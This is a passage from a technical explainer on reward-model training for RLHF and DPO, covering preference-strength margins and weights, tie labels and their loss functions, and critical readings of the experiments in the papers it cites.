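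An experiment at Anthropic by Bai and colleagues supports this. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first source, the untrained model, and another on the same number drawn equally from the three sources. They then trained a language model against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers preferred the language model from the mixed data, although accuracy had been lowest on pairs from the best source. The data on which a reward model is less accurate can therefore improve the language model most.

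The mixed data also contained responses more like those the language model would write during training, which may explain the gain. The experiment excluded the weakest preferences, so it doesn't show that comparisons between the very closest responses are worth collecting. Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further training once a language model's scores were high enough, so they kept gathering comparisons on the newest version.

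## Labels for the strength of a preference, and margins in the loss

The ranking loss records only which response won. A choice between hot and cold water for the wine stain counts the same as a choice between two good answers that differ in layout. Meta's annotators had given a preference strength with every choice, and Touvron and colleagues used it to train their helpfulness reward model. They subtracted a margin $m$, which grows with the strength label, from the score difference:

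$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1, and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Without a margin, the loss would be 0.69 if the two scores were equal and 2.13 if the chosen response trailed by 2. The gradient on each score has size $\sigma(m - (r_c - r_r))$, which is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.88 in the three cases. Training therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart long after the reward model has put them in the right order.

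The scores stop moving apart when annotators disagree enough to push them back. Suppose 73% of annotators pick A, and everyone who labels the pair uses the same strength label. The loss is lowest at the gap $d$ where the two pulls balance:

$$0.73\,\sigma(m - d) = 0.27\,\sigma(m + d).$$

Without a margin, the gap is the usual 1. A margin of 1 widens it to about 1.65, and a margin of 3 widens it to about 3.5. For a gap of 3.5, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that 97% of annotators pick A. The responses are still ranked correctly, and an evenly split pair still gets a gap of zero, but the scores no longer give the probability that an annotator picks one response over the other.

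### Llama 2's experiment

Touvron and colleagues compared two sets of margins with the plain ranking loss and measured reward model accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test set.

| Annotator's label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
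| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| **All pairs** | | | **62.5%** | **63.0%** | **62.9%** |

They conclude that margins help on clearly different responses, and that the larger margin helps more there but hurts on similar ones. The gains are small enough that sampling error matters. When two reward models are tested on the same $n$ pairs, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the pairs they order differently. If those pairs make up a share $q$ of the test set, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{q/n}$.

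Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 batches, so the helpfulness test set had at most 14,000 pairs. If two models ordered 10% of them differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be 0.27 points, and the average gain of 0.5 points from the small margin would be just under two standard errors. With half as many pairs, the gain would be 1.3 standard errors.

The gain of 1.6 points on the strongest preferences is more convincing. If a fifth of the test pairs had that label, the gain would be 1.9 to 2.7 standard errors. The drop on the closest pairs is weaker evidence, because the large margin scored only 0.2 points below no margin and 0.7 below the small one, and both differences could easily be chance. These calculations also leave out the variation between training runs. The final helpfulness model that Meta reported scored 63.2%, which matches none of the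 three averages, so something other than the choice among these margins can move the average by a few tenths of a point.

The gain from a margin also depends on the mix of pairs. On a test set with the invented early mix used above, where 30% of pairs have the strongest preferences and 15% the weakest, the large margin would raise average accuracy by 0.8 points. On the late mix, with 10% strongest and 40% weakest, the gain would be 0.4 points. Close pairs have a margin of zero, so the loss on them is unchanged and margins can help with them only indirectly.

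### Scores that split into two groups

Touvron and colleagues also found that the margin pushed scores on the test set towards the extremes and into two groups, and that the larger margin had a stronger effect. They warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift and recommend more work on calibrating the scores.

The effect of the split into two groups depends on how the developer uses the scores. Keeping the best of several responses depends only on their order, so stretching the scale changes nothing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Meta used for the later versions, also depends on the size of the differences, because it weighs each score against the penalty for moving away from the original model. Meta rescaled its scores to a standard mean and spread before using them in PPO, which corrects for stretching but keeps the two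 groups separate. If two good answers both fall in the upper group with nearly equal scores, the language model gets little signal about which is better.

### Why the gain shrank with more data

In 2024, Meta dropped the margin from the loss for its Llama 3 models but kept collecting preference-strength labels. It said the improvements from the margin diminished as the data grew, which is a weaker claim than saying margins don't work.

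One reason to expect this is that, with enough similar pairs, the reward model can learn the size of the gap from plain choices alone. How much a strength label adds can be worked out from the earlier account, in which the annotator feels a difference equal to the quality gap $d$ plus logistic noise. For estimating $d$, a plain pick carries information $p(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(d)$, and an exact report of the felt difference carries $1/3$. (This is Fisher information, the quantity that limits how precise an estimate can be.)

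| Quality gap | Plain picks needed to match one exact report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 7.4 |

A real strength label has only a few levels, so it gives somewhat less information than a continuous one would. On near-ties, a developer could get the same information by collecting about a third more plain choices. Strength labels are much more informative on pairs with a wide gap in quality, but those pairs become rarer as models improve.

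Meta also trained Llama 3 only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better". With Llama 2's small margins, every remaining pair would have had a margin of 1 or 2/3, and margins this similar contain little information about which preferences are stronger. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a related result for margins based on estimated preference strength. Margins alone brought only minor gains on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, where the differences were already large, but clear gains on the full dataset.

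### Weighting pairs instead of adding a margin

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength label outside the logarithm. Their loss, scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplies the ordinary ranking loss by $m$:

$$L = -m\,\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of it in the training data. The table compares the gradients for a pair marked "much better".

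| Lead of the chosen response | Plain ranking loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A margin hardly changes the gradient on a seriously misordered pair, because that gradient is already close to its maximum of 1. It mainly keeps widening the score gap on pairs that the reward model already orders correctly. A weight of 3 triples the gradient on misordered pairs, but has little effect once the preferred output scores well above the other.

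When a reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a margin can still give the pair a high loss, but the gradient widens the preferred response's lead. Wang and colleagues argue that this high loss could push the model away from the correct prediction, which is wrong for the pair itself. Any harm would have to come through other pairs, if training the model to meet the margin changes its scores for them.

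To compare the losses, Wang and colleagues used preference labels that the HelpSteer2 annotators gave alongside their ratings of each response. Three to five annotators labeled each pair, choosing among the three strengths in either direction, with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or the average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 training pairs. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 pairs with a known better response. Its "Chat-Hard" category contrasts good responses with great ones, so it comes closest to the pairs that strong models produce.

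| Loss | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | RewardBench, pretrained on ratings | Chat-Hard, pretrained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The last two columns are for reward models that first learned to predict each response's helpfulness rating. The weighted loss scored highest in all four columns, while the loss with a margin beat the plain loss in only two. But the sampling error of a RewardBench score is about half a point, and Wang and colleagues chose each model's learning rate and saved version by its RewardBench score. Each figure is the best of several attempts on the test, so a gap of 0.7 or 1.2 points is at best weak evidence that one loss is better.

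The advantage almost disappeared when they trained language models directly with the DPO versions of the three losses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which automatically compares a model's outputs with those of a GPT-4 model and corrects for length, the model trained with the plain loss scored 40.4, the one with the margin 41.1 and the one with the weight 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a second benchmark, all three scored within 0.3 points of each other.

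### An offset in direct preference optimization

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, applied the margin idea to DPO. If $d$ is the difference between the two DPO scores, their loss is $-\log\sigma(d - \Delta)$, where the offset $\Delta$ depends on how much better the chosen response is. In their main experiments, they set

$$\Delta = \log(s_c - s_r),$$

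where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are quality scores from people or from an automatic classifier.

The logarithm makes this offset quite different from Meta's margins. When the quality scores differ by less than 1, the offset is negative, so the loss allows the language model to score the chosen response slightly lower than the rejected one. If the model scores both responses equally, the gradient is $\delta/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta = s_c - s_r$. A difference of 0.1 gives a gradient of 0.09, a difference of 1 gives 0.5, the same as ordinary DPO, and a difference of 2 gives 0.67. At the start of training, the offset therefore works much like a weight that reduces the influence of close pairs.

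Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to score them. They ran DPO with and without the offset at many penalty settings and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both positivity and closeness to the original model. All of those runs used the offset with 5,000 and with 10,000 training pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic text, ordinary DPO made little difference with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset cut toxicity almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO had nearly caught up. The shrinking advantage resembles Meta's experience with Llama 3, on a far smaller scale.

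The only test that used human quality ratings was on summaries of Reddit posts, and its result was weaker. GPT-4 compared summaries from the two methods on 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures. Summaries from the method with the offset won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the average of 54% is only slight evidence that the offset helps.

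### Whether annotators use strength labels consistently

Every method so far needs a measure of how strong each preference is. People's strength labels contain some of that information, since Meta's reward model was much more accurate on pairs marked "significantly better" than on those marked "unsure". But the labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues' raw labels had a quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, which means, roughly, that half the variation in labels came from the pairs and half from differences between annotators. The figure combines disagreement over the winner with disagreement over strength, so it doesn't show how consistent the strength labels alone were.

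Agreement between annotators (kappa) rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread labels. They present this as evidence of reliable data, but choosing similar labels raises agreement even if nobody labels more carefully. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. The same annotators gave the ratings and the preferences, rating the responses just before comparing them, so the correlation mostly shows that people were consistent within one sitting.

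Clear definitions of the labels can help. Wang and colleagues' guidelines allowed "slightly better" only when the two responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. If only one was correct, it was labeled "much better". When everything else was equal, annotators had to choose the shorter response, which works against the preference for length described earlier. But under such definitions, the strength label depends partly on the type of difference. A correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one even if the error is subtle and many annotators would miss it.

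Annotators also use the labels differently. One may mark every noticeable difference "significantly better", while another reserves the label for dangerous errors. With a margin, the same response pair gets a different target depending on who labels it. With a weight, the annotator who uses the stronger label more often has up to three times as much influence on the reward model. A developer could partly correct this by comparing each label with that annotator's usual labels, provided that annotators receive similar mixes of pairs.

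Reward models can supply the strengths instead. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets each margin from the reward model's own confidence, to avoid the cost of human annotation. It concludes that the best margin is large enough to separate good responses from bad, but not so large that it penalises subtle differences. But if the reward model's confidence is low only because it failed to detect a real difference, a small margin does not correct the mistake.

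### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

People are often better at comparing things than at placing them on a scale, and Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, apply this to strength. An annotator sees two response pairs, each with a known winner, and says which preference is stronger. One pair might be the hot-water and cold-water answers, and the other two lists of sights in Lima. The first preference should be stronger, so its score gap should be larger. If $d_s$ is the gap in the stronger pair and $d_w$ the gap in the weaker one, the loss is

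$$L = -\log \sigma(d_s - d_w).$$

The weaker pair's gap, $d_w$, acts as the margin for the stronger pair, so nobody has to choose a value for the margin. Chittepu and colleagues hold $d_w$ fixed during each training step, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, they also limit $d_w$ to between zero and a maximum and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the model.

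They tested this with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. In the main experiment, a larger difference between the two responses' scores meant a stronger preference. They paired preferences in two ways. One used every preference equally often as the stronger of the pair, and the other paired them at random, so strong preferences filled that position more often. They used UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, to compare each model's answers with those from ordinary DPO.

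| Loss | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Weight from the scores | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, equal use | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The method with the highest accuracy didn't produce the best answers. Using weak and strong preferences equally improved accuracy on the weak ones and reduced it on the strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to noisy weak preferences. This supports Meta's view that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most, at least for a small model whose answers still vary a lot in quality.

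The eight-point gain in accuracy probably doesn't come from knowing which preference is stronger. When Chittepu and colleagues randomly reversed up to half of the strength comparisons, accuracy under equal use rose slightly, even though the comparisons carry no information about strength when half are reversed. Win rates fell in this test. In another test, which made errors more likely when two preferences had similar strength, win rates held steady or rose even at the highest noise setting. At that setting, two preferences whose score gaps differed by 9 points, the most a ten-point scale allows, would keep the correct order only 64% of the time.

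The number of training examples may explain part of the gain. Chittepu and colleagues used twice as many comparisons as preferences, so their method had twice as many training examples as the others. In a smaller experiment with 7,500 preferences, random pairing had a win rate of 57% when it used as many comparisons as preferences, below the 60% for a margin from the scores. With four times as many comparisons as preferences, random pairing reached 77%. A fair test would also give the other methods four times as much training.

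When GPT-4.1-mini compared 5,000 of the preferences instead, the win rate was 62.2%, against 56.9% for a margin from the scores. Neither experiment used human annotators. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the task is natural for people, but it requires reading four responses, often to two unrelated prompts, and the experiments don't show how often two people would agree.

### Margin or weight

Whether strength labels are used as weights or as margins can change which response scores higher. Suppose 60% of annotators mark A "slightly better" and 40% mark B "much better", and these labels have values of 1 and 3. If the values are used as weights, each vote for B counts three times, and B scores 0.69 higher than A. If they are used as margins, A scores about 0.40 higher than B, almost the same as with no strength labels. Weights suit a developer who believes that a strong preference should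 outvote a slightly larger number of weak ones, while margins may suit one who suspects that some people use strong words more freely.

Amini and colleagues give the margin a statistical meaning: $\sigma(d - m)$ is the probability that the felt difference exceeds $m$. In the Rao-Kupper model, the same formula gives the probability that an annotator picks A instead of calling a tie, with $m$ as the threshold. On this reading, though, "slightly better" should mean that the felt difference passed one threshold and fell short of the next. With thresholds of 1 and 2, its probability is

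$$\sigma(d - 1) - \sigma(d - 2).$$

This probability is highest at a gap of 1.5 and falls on either side. If a reward model scored a "slightly better" pair 5 apart, the loss based on this formula would be 3.5 and push the scores closer together. Meta's margin loss would be 0.02, because a margin sets a minimum gap but no maximum. The formula uses the labels more fully than a margin does, but it depends more on annotators sharing the same thresholds.

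A weight fits better than a margin if strength measures how much is at stake, as when "much better" means that one answer is wrong. It also fits better if strong labels are more reliable, as Wang and colleagues argue, because annotators are more likely to make mistakes on slight preferences. The experiments don't settle the choice. Weights gave more accurate reward models in HelpSteer2-Preference, but in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments they produced worse answers than margins from the same scores.

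A developer can check what its strength labels mean by having a second person independently label a sample of pairs. If second annotators choose the same winner much more often on pairs marked "significantly better" than on pairs with weaker labels, the labels reflect how widely people share the preference, and the threshold reading is reasonable. If they agree about equally often at every strength, the labels reflect personal habits or a judgement of the stakes, and a margin based on them would widen score gaps for reasons unrelated to the quality gap.

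## Allowing annotators to call a tie, and learning from ties

Annotators who rate the strength of a preference still have to pick a winner. Meta's annotators, for example, could mark a choice "negligibly better / unsure", but only after picking one of the two responses. A tie option lets an annotator record that they see no difference in quality between two answers about removing a wine stain. The developer then has to decide how to use ties in training, because the ranking loss needs a chosen response and a rejected one.

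### What the label can record

An annotation interface can offer no tie option, a single tie label, or separate tie labels for when both responses are good and when both are bad. The table lists what each design records when an annotator has no preference.

| | Both answers good | Both answers wrong | Annotator can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced choice** | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| **One tie label** | Tie | Tie | Tie |
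| **Separate labels** | Both good | Both bad | Depends on the guidelines |

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow et al., 2026) used human annotators to check the automatic scoring of a reasoning benchmark. Annotators saw a question, the correct answer and two anonymous responses, and chose "A", "B", "Tie" (equally good) or "Both bad / cannot judge". They were told to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and formatting only if the responses were otherwise equal. In the 1,000 comparisons between single responses, they chose "Tie" 36.8% of the time and "Both bad / cannot judge" 12.4% of the time, so almost half had no winner. The questions had right and wrong answers, and two correct responses usually tie under these rules, so open-ended prompts would probably produce fewer ties.

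Sun and colleagues counted both labels as half a win for each side in their analysis, which discards the distinction between the labels. A reward model trained with the ranking loss would discard it too, because that loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

The separate labels are still useful for monitoring. If a model is improving, its ties should move from "both bad" to "both good" over successive labelling rounds, and a single tie label would hide that shift. It also helps to give "cannot judge" its own button. If it shares one with "both bad", a rise in that label could mean the answers got worse or the questions got too hard for the annotators.

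### Ties that annotators agree on

A tie is one annotator's judgement about two responses, and several annotators can share it. Ties and disagreement both become more common as the quality gap closes, but a tie is not in itself a sign of disagreement.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students in computer science independently compared 100 pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. They knew the correct answer to each problem and chose among four labels.

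| Label | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| B is better | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Both equally good | 23 | 23 | 18 |
| Both equally bad | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| **All ties** | **53** | **41** | **48** |

Any two annotators gave the same label to between 75 and 83 of the output pairs. All three agreed on 70 pairs, and each chose a different label on only five. Fleiss' kappa, which extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters, was 0.71. The annotators also distinguished good ties from bad ones consistently. Merging the two tie labels makes annotators 1 and 2 agree on one more output pair and doesn't change agreement for the other two pairs of annotators.

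This is far more agreement than the tie formulas predict at the settings used so far. In the Rao-Kupper model, if annotators call a tie on half of equally good pairs, two annotators give such a pair the same label only 37.5% of the time. To reach the 78% average agreement among Li and colleagues' annotators, each annotator would have to call a tie on about 88% of these pairs. That requires a tie threshold of about 2.75 on the score scale, compared with 1.1 for calling a tie half the time.

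Such a wide threshold makes sense here because the guidelines told annotators to mark "equally good" when both solutions reached the correct answer without a clear logical flaw, even if they preferred the style of one. A rule like this gives tie labels roughly the same meaning across annotators. Without one, each annotator sets their own threshold and may mark a tie just because they are in a hurry.

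The audit sample has an unusually high share of ties. Qwen3-235B, a language model that had also labelled the 100 pairs, called 40 of them ties, but it called only about 10% ties in a random 10,000 of the pairs it labelled for training data. The audit therefore shows that people can agree on ties when there are many of them, but it doesn't show how common ties are in general.

### What a forced choice does to near-ties

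Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about the wine stain. With a tie button, 48 pick A, 11 pick B and 41 call a tie. The Rao-Kupper model predicts these shares for a quality gap of 1 when equally good answers tie half the time. If the developer removes the button, the 41 have to pick A or B, and the labels depend on how they choose.

They may toss a mental coin. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume this and work out the consequences. Each tie then acts on average as half a vote for each response. A receives 68 or 69 votes, and a reward model trained on them learns a gap of about 0.78 instead of 1. In general, if $d$ is the true gap and $\theta$ the Rao-Kupper tie parameter, the learned gap is

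$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

The added term has the opposite sign to $d$, so it shrinks every gap. Its size never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 when equally good responses tie half the time ($\theta = 3$).

Annotators forced to choose may instead follow the small difference they feel, so that someone who would have called a tie because A seems only a little better picks A. In this case 73 of the 100 choose A, which matches the Bradley-Terry formula for a gap of 1. Forcing a choice then does no harm, and it records information that the tie button would have hidden.

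Or they may all rely on the same irrelevant feature, such as length. If B is longer and most of the 41 pick it for that reason, B could win the vote 52 to 48, and the reward model would learn the wrong order.

Liu and colleagues' proof holds only if annotators pick at random when they see a tie, and the researchers didn't test whether people do this. Their paper describes a procedure that could test it, in which annotators can call a tie but are then asked to pick a winner anyway. If two annotators' follow-up picks on the same pairs agree about half the time, the picks are random. If they agree more often, the developer can check whether the picks favor longer answers or match those of annotators who saw a clear winner.

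The closest evidence comes from Qwen3-235B's labels in the mathematics audit. Qwen could call a tie but did so less readily than people. When both solutions were correct and essentially the same, it sometimes picked a winner because of slightly different notation or an extra line of checking. When both were wrong, it tended to favour the one whose final number was closer to the right answer. Li and colleagues point out that a closer answer reached by unsound reasoning isn't really better. People who can't call a tie might pick winners for similar reasons, but the study doesn't show this because all its human annotators could call one.

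### Dropping ties, or splitting them

The easiest way to train on data with ties is to delete them and apply the ranking loss to the rest. In the example, this leaves 48 votes for A and 11 for B, and the learned gap is 1.47. Deleting ties widens the gap because people who felt little difference were more likely to call a tie. Under Davidson's model, however, deletion does not harm the scores, as explained earlier. Whether or not that model holds, the reward model never learns that two responses should score about the same.

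The next option keeps each tie and splits it, which makes it half a win for each response:

$$L_{\text{half}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d).$$

Here $d$ is the amount by which the reward model scores A above B. The loss is lowest at $d = 0$, so training pulls the scores of tied responses together. This treatment dates back to the paper that introduced the modern form of the method, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Christiano and colleagues had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and games. People could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. An "equally good" label gave each clip a target probability of one half, and the researchers left out the pairs that people couldn't compare. OpenAI also used ties as 50% labels to train the reward model for WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered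 questions using a web browser.

In the example, half-win labels give a gap of 0.78, the same as if everyone who called a tie had picked a winner by coin toss. A developer who adds half-wins to a Bradley-Terry reward model therefore gets the compression that Liu and colleagues derive, but without the random variation of coin tosses.

### Giving ties a probability of their own

The remaining option is to replace the Bradley-Terry formula with one that includes a tie probability, and to train the model to maximize the probability of the observed labels, including ties. Chen and colleagues did this for DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas, calling the resulting methods DPO-RK and DPO-D.

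For DPO-RK, let $\alpha = \log\theta$ be the tie threshold and $d$ the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The losses for a win and for a tie are

$$L_{\text{win}} = -\log\sigma(d-\alpha),$$

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(d-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-d-\alpha) - \log(\theta^2-1).$$

The loss for a win is the ranking loss with a fixed margin of $\alpha$, so the chosen response has to lead by more than the threshold before the loss becomes small. The loss for a tie is the sum of two such losses, one with A as the winner and one with B, plus a constant that doesn't affect training. No scores can make both losses small, and their sum is lowest at $d = 0$.

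For DPO-D, the losses are

$$L_{\text{win}} = \log\left(1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}\right), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = L_{\text{win}} + \tfrac{d}{2} - \log 2\nu.$$

The loss for a tie is again lowest at $d=0$.

The table compares the methods on one pair that an annotator marked as a tie. It gives the loss and gradient size for several leads of A over B, with $\theta=3$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu=1$ for Davidson, the values Chen and colleagues used.

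| Lead of A | Half-win loss | Half-win gradient | Rao-Kupper loss | Rao-Kupper gradient | Davidson gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.48 | 3.08 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

When the reward model scores A two points above B but the annotator calls a tie, the Rao-Kupper loss pulls the scores together almost twice as hard as the half-win loss and three times as hard as Davidson's. If the annotator had picked A instead, the Rao-Kupper loss would be 0.34, with a gradient of 0.29 pushing the scores further apart, while the plain ranking loss would be 0.13, with a gradient of 0.12.

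Over all 100 annotators, the treatments lead to these estimates of the gap:

| Treatment of the 41 ties | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.47 |
| Half a win each | 0.78 |
| Rao-Kupper, $\theta = 3$ | 1.0 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 1.55 |

The Rao-Kupper loss recovers the true gap because the votes came from the Rao-Kupper model. Every treatment scores A above B, so the choice of treatment wouldn't change reward model accuracy on this pair. It would change how strongly the scores push a language model towards A during reinforcement learning, relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model.

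In DPO, a tie means something slightly different because scores are relative to the frozen reference model. A gap of zero means that the model has kept the reference model's relative odds for the two responses, which may be far from even. Tied pairs therefore keep the model close to its starting point, and Chen and colleagues describe this effect as regularisation.

### Where the tied pairs came from

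Three groups published the Rao-Kupper loss for DPO between September and November 2024. The last was Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO* (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization). None trained on ties that people had labelled.

| | How they obtained ties | Share of ties in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | Smallest difference in an automatic quality score | Half |
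| Chen and colleagues, summaries | Smallest gap according to a DPO model | About 15% |
| Liu and colleagues | A language model called the responses equally good | Varied, up to all |
| Guo and colleagues | Both responses had the same overall score from GPT-4 | 0% to 30% |

These ties are near-ties that an algorithm picked out. An automatic scorer can give the same score to two responses that a careful reader would rank, and different scores to two that a reader would call a tie. Guo and colleagues give an example from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored. Two responses to a question about Ninette de Valois's profession both say that she was a dancer or choreographer and founded the Royal Ballet. Both scored 8.5, although one also claims a confidence of 95%. The version of the dataset that many developers train on still marks one as chosen and the other as rejected.

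### Translation and summaries

For translation, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each source sentence. An automatic measure, BLEURT, scored each translation against a human reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, where people had already made forced choices, the researchers trained a DPO model on the whole dataset. For each post, they then marked the pair that this model separated least as a tie, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs.

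Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data made the results worse at almost every distance from the reference model. In translation, DPO treated the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner, much as an annotator would under a forced choice. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained with the same tied pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the reference model.

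A developer who already drops ties would therefore gain little peak performance from these losses. The developer would, however, reach the same performance with a smaller change to the model, which matters if large changes damage its other abilities.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could tell tied pairs of translations from clear ones on held-out data split evenly between the two. A model classified a pair as a tie if "tie" was the most probable label under the Rao-Kupper formula.

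| Training | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

These figures are for the weakest of three penalties for departing from the reference model. Accuracy was lower with stronger penalties, but DPO-RK still came first. DPO-D did about as well under its own formula, with 73.8% overall.

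The model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a probability near 0 or 1, so it strongly preferred one of two translations with almost the same quality. Its score gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, against an average gap of 8.2 on clear pairs. For DPO-RK, these figures were 1.3 and 2.9, so the gaps were smaller overall but shrank much more on ties. A developer who drops every tie from the training data and then uses the scores for reinforcement learning risks rewarding differences that don't exist.

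The test was easier than real annotation because Chen and colleagues used only the pairs with the widest and narrowest gaps, out of 496 possible pairs among the 32 translations of each sentence. Most pairs in a labelling round fall between those extremes. Their main experiments also left out half-win labels. Ordinary DPO was given false winners for the tied pairs, so DPO-RK's advantage may come just from marking those pairs as ties, which half-win labels would also do.

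### Ties that language models labelled

Liu and colleagues used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to judge whether the two responses in each of Anthropic's comparisons were equally good. People had already picked winners in these comparisons. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 (about 0.5%) as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%). The two models evidently had very different thresholds, and both called ties far more rarely than people do on chatbot sites.

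With so few ties, training on the full dataset would have shown little effect. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on smaller sets with a rising share of tied pairs, using either DPO or the Rao-Kupper loss at $\theta=5$. One of the two large models labelled the ties and the other judged the results. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties grew, and it won well over half the comparisons when every training pair was tied. With ties labelled by Llama, the Rao-Kupper version won more than half at every share above 20%, but it did slightly worse with Qwen's labels, possibly because Qwen called too many pairs ties.

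The result with only ties doesn't show that the tie loss taught the model anything useful. At the start of DPO training, the model is identical to its reference, so every score gap is zero. The gradient of the tie loss is also zero at that point, so training only on ties leaves the model unchanged. The result therefore compares an unchanged model with one trained on people's choices between near-identical responses. The unchanged model won, which suggests that training on those choices made the other model worse.

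Setting $\theta = 5$ doesn't fit the labels either. At that value, the formula implies that equally good responses tie two thirds of the time, so a tie rate of 0.5% across the dataset would require very large quality gaps in almost every pair. Liu and colleagues chose 5 because it gave the best accuracy in a separate forced-choice experiment, where $\theta$ set the size of a correction for the shrinkage they had derived.

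That experiment used a 160-million-parameter model and no tie labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 53.3% without the correction and 60.4% with it at $\theta=5$. All four reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, so the test set probably had only 240 pairs, which would give each figure a standard error of about three points. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen.

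The correction, as written, has the wrong sign. According to the paper's theorem, the shrunken gap should be passed to the loss so that the learned scores can settle at the full gap. But the procedure subtracts the shrinkage term, which is negative when the gap is positive, so it passes a widened gap instead. That would make the learned scores even smaller than with no correction. If the experiments followed the written procedure, the gains had some other cause.

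### Equal scores in UltraFeedback

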